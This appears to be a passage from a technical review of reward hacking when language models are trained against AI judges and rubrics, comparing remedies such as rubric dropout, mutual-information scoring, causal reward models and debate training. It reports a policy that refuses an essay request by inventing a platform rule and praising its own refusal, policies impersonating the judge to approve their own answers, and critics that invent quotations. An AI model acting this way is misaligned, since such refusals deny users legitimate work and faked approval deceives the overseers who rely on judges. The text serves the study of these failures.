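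The measure works because the policy writes good responses when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel scored those responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak grader, always at least 0.45 higher than the responses the policy wrote without the rubric. They provide a stable target, and a policy that learns to exploit the grader presumably stops moving towards it.

But the target is only as good as the rubric. Under the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. So the gap can be a sign that a policy is exploiting the grader, but it can't show what the rubric has left out.

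### When the exploit also fools the gold judge

A stronger judge is a useful reference only if the policy's tricks don't work on it, and the deceptive policy that Liu and colleagues trained also fooled GPT-4.1. Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their strong grader. The gold judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on the results. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning first.

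Most policies trained against the judges that scored directly eventually earned the maximum score of 9, while their gold scores rose at first and later fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and giving a judge rubrics written by the gold judge did not prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together. The gold score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. A developer comparing the two curves would have seen no sign of hacking.

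The reward hacking was visible in the responses. When a user requested a 350-word essay about habits, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, saying that platform rules prohibited it from writing text. It then inserted a marker for the end of the response, praised its own refusal and made up a rule against exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all 100 of the outputs they read. They had already written the judge's prompt to guard against such tricks, and further changes to the prompt did not help.

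To see why the comparison failed, suppose each judge's score is true quality plus a bonus for some trick. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

training judge's bonus − gold judge's bonus.

If the trick adds 6 points to both the training judge's score and the gold judge's, the difference is zero, however bad the response is. The reasoning judges may have inherited the gold judge's blind spots by imitating its reasoning. Consistent with this, reasoning judges trained without that imitation led to policies that fooled only the training judge. Developers can't see an ordinary judge's bonus, whereas Wang and colleagues added theirs themselves.

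The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict how the gold judge would rate the policies trained against them. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly had an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 0.86. But the gold judge marked down the policy trained against the direct-scoring judge and gave high ratings to the one trained against the reasoning judge.

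### Dropping criteria at random

Another approach is to make the rubric harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They score all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. They tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for science. The table gives the gold judge's scores in percent. "Late" is the average over training steps 400 to 600.

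| Policy and test | No dropout: peak | No dropout: late | 50% dropout: peak | 50% dropout: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and it barely changed the peak scores. A developer with access to the gold judge could get most of the benefit by saving the policy at its peak.

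Some of the gains may also be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which they ran twice. One run scored 26.2, which is 3.0 points higher than training without dropout, but the other showed no gain, at 23.1. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between those two runs.

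Yang and colleagues suggest why dropout might help. Dropout shrinks a response's average lead over its group by the same factor whether the lead comes from one criterion or several, and GRPO's rescaling largely removes that factor. But a lead of a given size varies more under dropout when it comes from fewer criteria. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Exploits that rely on one criterion therefore earn a less reliable reward. The researchers present this as motivation and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

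Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, so an exploit may still earn credit after one copy is dropped. With two copies and 50% dropout, at least one remains 75% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which lowers that figure to 50%. It raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. The largest gain again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, but ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair of runs for that policy.

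Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their gold judge is not ground truth, so they look only at whether the two judges' curves diverge and ignore the size of the gap. A gold judge that is too strict by a constant amount would lower its whole curve, but couldn't make it fall while the training score rises. They note that this reasoning fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes. This happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the gold judge became more generous as the policy learned to deceive it. Diverging curves are therefore some evidence of hacking, but curves that rise together are only weak evidence against it.

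### Measuring shared information

Economists faced a similar problem when they wanted to pay people for honest reports that nobody could check. Their solution, peer prediction, compares each report with other people's reports on the same subject. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes mutual information as a promising basis for such payments. The mutual information between two reports measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

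Suppose two reviewers check whether proofs are valid. Half of the proofs are valid, and each reviewer is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree on 82% of the proofs, and their verdicts share 0.32 bits of information. If the first reviewer reverses a random fifth of their own verdicts, agreement falls to 69% and the shared information to 0.11 bits. If that reviewer instead calls every proof valid, the shared information is zero.

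These are examples of the data-processing inequality. If Y₁ and Y₂ are two reports, and θ(Y₁) is any rewriting of the first that uses only Y₁ and independent chance, then

I(θ(Y₁); Y₂) ≤ I(Y₁; Y₂),

where I is mutual information. Headings, padding and self-praise add no information about the task, so they can't raise this quantity. A score that measured it exactly would therefore give no reward for the truth-independent exploits that are so effective against ordinary judges.

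But the inequality doesn't guarantee honesty. If the first reviewer reverses every verdict, the reports still share 0.32 bits, even though that reviewer is now wrong 90% of the time. The Bullshit Index has the same weakness with consistent liars.

### Estimating it with a language model

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so researchers estimate it with language models. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, introduced an estimator called GEM and tested it on peer reviews. It compares a candidate review x with another review y of the same paper and calculates

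log P(y given x) − log P(y),

where a language model supplies the probabilities. The score is high if reading the candidate makes the other review easier to predict. The other review can be mediocre, but its errors should be independent of the candidate's. GPT-4o first rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that shared wording counts for less. A variant, GEM-S, also gives the language model the paper's abstract, so that a review earns little for repeating it.

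Xu and colleagues altered reviews of machine learning papers. They then compared how many standard deviations the reviews' scores changed under GEM and when GPT-4o graded the reviews directly.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Replace with a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
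| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o gave higher scores to reviews invented by a model that had seen only the abstract, while both versions of GEM gave them lower scores. Neither version rewarded rephrasing or padding, though GPT-4o's initial rewriting is probably part of the reason. GPT-4o did slightly better on student reviews graded by an instructor, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM.

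Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler estimate that doesn't need token probabilities. They show a language model two responses and ask it whether both came from the same source, such as the same article to summarize. In real pairs they did, and in shuffled pairs they didn't. The score is the share of real pairs that the model labels "same source" minus the share of shuffled pairs that it labels the same way. This is Youden's J again, but computed on real and shuffled pairs instead of right and wrong answers. It gives a lower bound on a form of mutual information based on total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

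The researchers tested the measure under attack by altering summaries of Reddit posts without changing their meaning. The table gives the probability that a method scores a pair of faithful summaries above a pair containing a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. The judge used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to decide which of two summaries was better. They had to average the judge's verdicts over many comparisons to get a usable score.

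| Attack | Shared information | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the case of every fifth character | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Standardize the format and add tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Add a string of Xs | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Insert short codes at intervals | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Without an attack, the new measure, shared information, scored 0.772, and the judge given the source scored 0.655. The new measure lost some accuracy under every attack but always scored higher than the judge. It did much worse on peer reviews, scoring 0.544 even without an attack.

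None of these attacks came from a policy that had trained against the measure. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) did train with peer prediction in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They scored each answer by how much it helped a small model predict other models' answers, then used DPO to train on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. An 8-billion-parameter model previously fine-tuned to deceive regained most of its lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. But DPO trained on a fixed set of answers, so the policy could not keep searching for weaknesses in the scoring model.

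### Where shared information misleads

The data-processing inequality limits the true mutual information, but a policy earns reward from an estimate of it. In Robertson and Koyejo's experiment, all four attacks raised the average score, by 0.03 to 0.11, although they added nothing useful. Some inserted codes calculated from the source post, so two summaries of the same post would contain matching codes. A stock phrase that appears in every response can cause a similar problem. It carries no information, but a language model that doesn't account for this may treat a match as evidence that one response helps predict the other.

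The inequality also doesn't apply to a policy that adds information from the source. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a response could score higher by including as many specific details as possible, useful or not. They did not test this attack, but it would probably produce the same long, crowded responses as a rubric that gives credit for what a response includes.

A false response can also make clear which source it is about. In the peer-review test, faithful reviews averaged 0.901 and reviews that misrepresented a paper's results averaged 0.893. In the news test, summaries rewritten as conspiracy theories scored 0.623, almost as high as the human-written ones at 0.636.

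*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) removes the need for a second model. The same model answers a task repeatedly, then answers other tasks until one of its answers matches its first answer. If it gives an answer on 80% of attempts at this task but only 10% of attempts at tasks in general, the expected score for that answer is 0.8/0.1 − 1 = 7. On average over tasks and answers, the score correctly estimates a form of mutual information between the task and the answer. However, a consistently wrong answer gets the same score as a consistently right one, and a model could get the highest possible score by copying the question.

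Comparing different models avoids that trick, but the models may share mistakes. Suppose a reference model answers balanced yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A perfect model agrees with it on 80% of the questions, so their answers share 0.28 bits of information. An exact copy of the reference model always agrees with it and shares 1 bit, the maximum, although it is wrong on 20% of the questions. Training on this score would favour the copy over the perfect model. Xu and colleagues warn of the same problem with peer reviews. If GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first, so they require references that contain original information from people.

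## Can training be arranged so that only better answers pay?

Length corrections and judges hardened against empty responses, such as Master-RM, each address a known exploit, and a policy can learn to use another. A more general remedy would remove the reward for every feature unrelated to quality, including features nobody has thought of. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the grader before training starts, and by training a critic to attack the policy's answers.

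### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In preference data, a feature can accompany better responses without being the reason people prefer them. If 80% of preferred responses are longer than their rivals, a reward model can predict 80% of the choices by counting tokens. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem with a causal graph in which a preference may depend on how well each response serves the prompt, or on "artifacts", features of the responses that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. Ordinary training data pairs each prompt only with responses to that prompt. When artifacts and quality are correlated in such data, it can't be used to determine which of the two people were choosing.

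The researchers therefore combine each prompt's own preferred and rejected responses with the preferred and rejected responses borrowed from two other prompts. They treat any response to the prompt as better than any borrowed one, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 new comparisons. They treat any two borrowed responses as tied, which gives another 6.

Suppose 60% of preferred responses use bold type and 40% of rejected ones do. In the original comparisons, winners use bold type 20 percentage points more often than losers. In the eight new comparisons with a winner, preferred and rejected responses each make up half of the winners and half of the losers, so winners and losers both use bold type 50% of the time. Across all nine comparisons, the difference is about 2 points.

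Liu and colleagues claim that this training removes any causal link from artifacts to preferences, but the arithmetic supports only something weaker, because the original comparisons are still in the data. A reward model could also learn to reward bold type only when a response is on topic, which would fit the old and new comparisons equally well. The method also does not address exploits that depend on the prompt, such as agreeing with the user.

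They started with 700,000 comparisons and added about 1.7 million, keeping only new ones that an ordinary reward model predicted badly. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its mathematics and coding questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

They also tested the reward model by using it to train a policy. They had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write several responses to each prompt, ranked them with each reward model, and trained the policy on the best and worst with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 52.5% with the new reward model and 33.5% with an ordinary one. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 43.3% and 41.1%, but the new policy's responses were 29% shorter. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from winning about as often with shorter responses.

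In another test, Liu and colleagues planted an exploit by adding the same opening phrase to 10% of the preferred training responses. In best-of-n selection, the new reward model chose responses with that phrase less often than an ordinary one did.

### Changing one cause of quality at a time

Borrowed responses mainly teach a reward model to check whether a response fits its prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons that teach it what makes one fitting response better than another. In the paper's method, CROME, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

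A rewrite rarely changes only one thing. In one of the paper's examples, making an answer about global warming more accurate also made it longer. To stop the reward model from learning to reward the length, CROME presents pairs like this again under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither version answers the new question, so the differences between them should earn nothing. If the two scores differ by Δ, the training loss for a tied pair is

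−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

In the paper's 2025 version, the researchers compare this with other ways of making pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as paraphrasing a response or rewriting the worse response so that it has the better one's content but keeps its own style. Training with each kind of tied pair worked better than training without any, and unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench.

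They also prove that, in an idealized setting, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that changing a cause of quality does not change any irrelevant feature, which does not hold in the global-warming example.

The table compares CROME with an ordinary reward model and with the researchers' own version of RRM, all three based on the same Gemma model. The last three rows give results for policies after DPO training.

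| Measure | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy when the correct response is at least 50 tokens shorter | 64.4% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
| Policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| Policy's win rate, unadjusted | 77.7% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Policy's average response length (characters) | 3,572 | 3,774 | 3,445 |

CROME seems to have lost most of its length bias on fixed pairs, but the policy trained with it wrote responses only 4% shorter than the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. RRM made responses 6% longer here, though it made them 29% shorter in its own paper. These results fit the proof by Lamparth and colleagues that tests on fixed responses can't show how a correction will change a policy.

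CROME was also slightly but consistently better at choosing correct solutions from several attempts at GSM8K problems. But on the mathematics part of the newer RewardBench2, it scored 61.7%, below the ordinary reward model's 63.9%.

### Giving paraphrases the same score

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, including paraphrasing, adding typing errors, and adding irrelevant text or code. All the leading reward models they tested became less accurate, sometimes worse than chance. In the mathematics questions, every correct solution put its answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from above 95% to as little as 73%.

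Their remedy is a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The training loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where s is the human rating of response y to prompt x, y′ is a paraphrase by Llama-3-70B, and α is 10. This turns the rewording test into a training objective. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the penalty.

| Part of the benchmark | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Loss from alteration |
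|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost on hard chat questions when the pairs were altered, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety questions, accuracy fell on both the original and the altered pairs. Wu and colleagues argue that the altered pairs are the better measure, because reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. But a paraphrase keeps a response's mistakes, so the penalty trains a reward model to ignore wording but not to detect errors.

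Wu and colleagues tested the reward model in best-of-64 selection and in one round of fine-tuning a policy on the selected responses. The LLM judge, Llama-3-70B, had also written the paraphrases. It preferred the resulting responses to those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

The CROME paper also uses reWordBench, and reports that CROME was on average 9.1 points more accurate than RRM across 23 alterations. Very large gains on prompts designed to bypass safety rules raised that average, and the median gain was 5.6 points. CROME was 31.1 points less accurate than RRM on an alteration that adds each program in a pair after the end of the other, where the added code never runs.

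### Editing the reward head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model converts a response into a list of numbers, h, and its last step, the reward head, computes the score as a weighted sum, w · h. The researchers collect pairs in which the reward model preferred a flawed response to a good one. For each kind of flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats, they average the difference in h between the flawed and good responses. The edit is

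w_new = w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies along these average differences.

With α = 1, the score no longer depends on those directions. The researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, which reverse the old preference instead of just removing it. At 2.5, the edited model penalizes the directions 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward them. Good responses that share some of the same features may lose reward too. Fein and colleagues had this problem when they tried to remove a preference for agreeing with mistaken users.

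Liu, Bo and colleagues tested eight reward models on pairs of good and flawed responses, many of them about law and compliance. They targeted the three or four kinds of flaw that each model handled worst. On average across the eight models, the good response scored higher in 62.3% of targeted pairs before the edit, 86.2% after it, and 69.6% after the better of two kinds of fine-tuning. The paper's text gives somewhat smaller gains of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 over fine-tuning. The text also reports that all eight models improved on flaws that the edit did not target, but the paper's table shows three getting worse.

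HARVE's tests used only fixed pairs, with no selection or policy training. RRM, CROME and the paraphrase penalty did influence a policy, but in those experiments the policy did not keep writing new responses and learning from their scores, which is how policies have found most of the exploits described so far.

### A critic that gains from mistakes

Debate training adds an opponent that learns alongside the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, tests this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A solver answers a mathematics problem, a critic argues against the solution, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

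One policy, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both solver and critic. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which isn't trained. The judge solves 66.7% of the test problems on its own, and the policy starts slightly below that but soon overtakes it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. Developers would use the critic only during training and, according to the team's post about the study, would keep only the solver's first response at deployment.

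A critic might help because it can point to a real mistake only when there is one. Suppose a confident tone leads the judge to accept 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones. Its discrimination, the difference between those rates, is 0.10. If the critic's objections lower the rates to 85% and 35%, discrimination rises to 0.50. But if the critic makes the judge harsher on all answers and lowers both rates by 30 points, discrimination stays at 0.10.

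### Measuring how far verdicts follow the truth

The debate researchers track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and let FP and TN be the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

This is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and correctness. It runs from −1 to 1, like discrimination (J), and the two are closely related:

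MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))),

where p is the share of answers that are correct and q the share that the judge accepts. In the first section's example of 100 responses, MCC falls from 0.69 to 0.09 while discrimination falls from 0.70 to 0.05.

The researchers treat a falling MCC as reward hacking, but MCC, like discrimination, can fall when no hacking has occurred. In the earlier example of a policy left with only subtle errors, MCC falls from 0.48 to 0.13 although the policy has not exploited the judge. The researchers also measured accuracy, which shows that hacking did occur when they trained without a critic. MCC fell, and accuracy rose briefly and then declined while the reward kept rising.

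### Nearly half of the gap

With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but peaked higher and stayed close to that peak. These are the peak accuracies on problems the policy had not trained on.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.30% |

Training on correct answers beat training against the judge alone by 4.67 points, and adding the critic recovered 2.11 of them:

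(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is sensitive to small errors. It would be 57% if the single run with correct answers had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

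They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays accurate is much safer.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that learns more slowly would presumably take longer to find exploits. Running the judge-only baseline at the same reduced rate would help separate this effect from the critic's. Slow learning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the solver's accuracy peaked higher than the baseline's.

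### What the policy learned without a critic

In the baseline runs, the policy learned to impersonate the judge or the critic and approve its own answer. It did this in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

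In one example, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy counted the 128 possible sets of earlier letters still on the pile and assumed that letter 9 always came next. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The policy then added a long passage of invented approval, including a claim that the critic could find no flaws, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the policy's reasoning and accepted the answer.

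A policy can add invented approval to any answer to any question, and one experiment suggests that this makes such tricks easier to learn. When the training set was cut to a fifth of its problems, the policy trained on correct answers lost much more of its reward on new problems than the policy trained against the judge. The researchers conclude that fooling the judge generalizes more easily than mathematics, perhaps because the judge has much the same weaknesses on every question. This fits Zhang's finding that errors specific to one problem did not spread.

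### The critic hacked the judge too

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think the critic is likely to hack its reward without some such restriction. But a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

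The limit did not make the critic honest. In most runs, its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting brought it more reward. Some of its objections were about real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording. The critic also used bold type and capital letters, and told the judge it had found a catastrophic flaw. The team accepts some dishonesty from the critic if the solver's first answer improves, and compares the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer.

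A weaker judge needed more help. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, its verdicts were most reliable if the solver could reply to the critic, less reliable with a critic alone, and least reliable without one. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a single critique. The arguments were poor, though. The critic often invented quotations from the solution when the solver could not reply, and the solver's replies used capital letters and accusations.

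Another idea was to show the judge two solutions and reward the one it preferred. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the baseline judge. If both solutions are wrong, one of them still wins, so the reward must depend on something other than correctness. Making the judge answer first, as Zhou did, might not be enough here either, because this judge fails a third of the problems.

The researchers also trained a critic directly on the correct verdicts. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge. Even a critic that can recognise a wrong solution may therefore struggle to change the judge's verdict.

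### Debates that made the judge worse

Another team trained debaters on mathematics in 2026 and found that solvers improved while critics increasingly misled the judge. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker judge was Llama-3.1-8B. With this judge, the solver became more accurate with a critic than without one, but less accurate than a policy trained on correct answers. With a stronger judge, all the methods gave similar accuracy. These results came from a single random seed.

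In the version where the critic spoke twice, the weaker judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to agree with the solution at first and then call it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can still improve under a judge like this, because most of the reward can still go to correct answers. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Its discrimination is only 0.09, but if half of the answers are correct, 10 of every 11 it accepts are correct. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that policies did much better when a checker rejected correct answers than when it accepted wrong ones. However, the critic may eventually persuade the judge to reject everything, which would leave the solver with nothing to learn from.

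The Google DeepMind researchers think the studies differ partly because the other team's starting policy could already solve most of its problems. That team had limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, probably to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind critic's word limit may also matter.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test a different debate game on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

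The debate experiments all used tasks with checkable answers. In essays or advice, a critic may have no definite error to point to, and the DeepMind researchers expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. They suggest measuring progress on such tasks with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues found in their work on reasoning judges that a policy can learn tricks that also fool the stronger judge.
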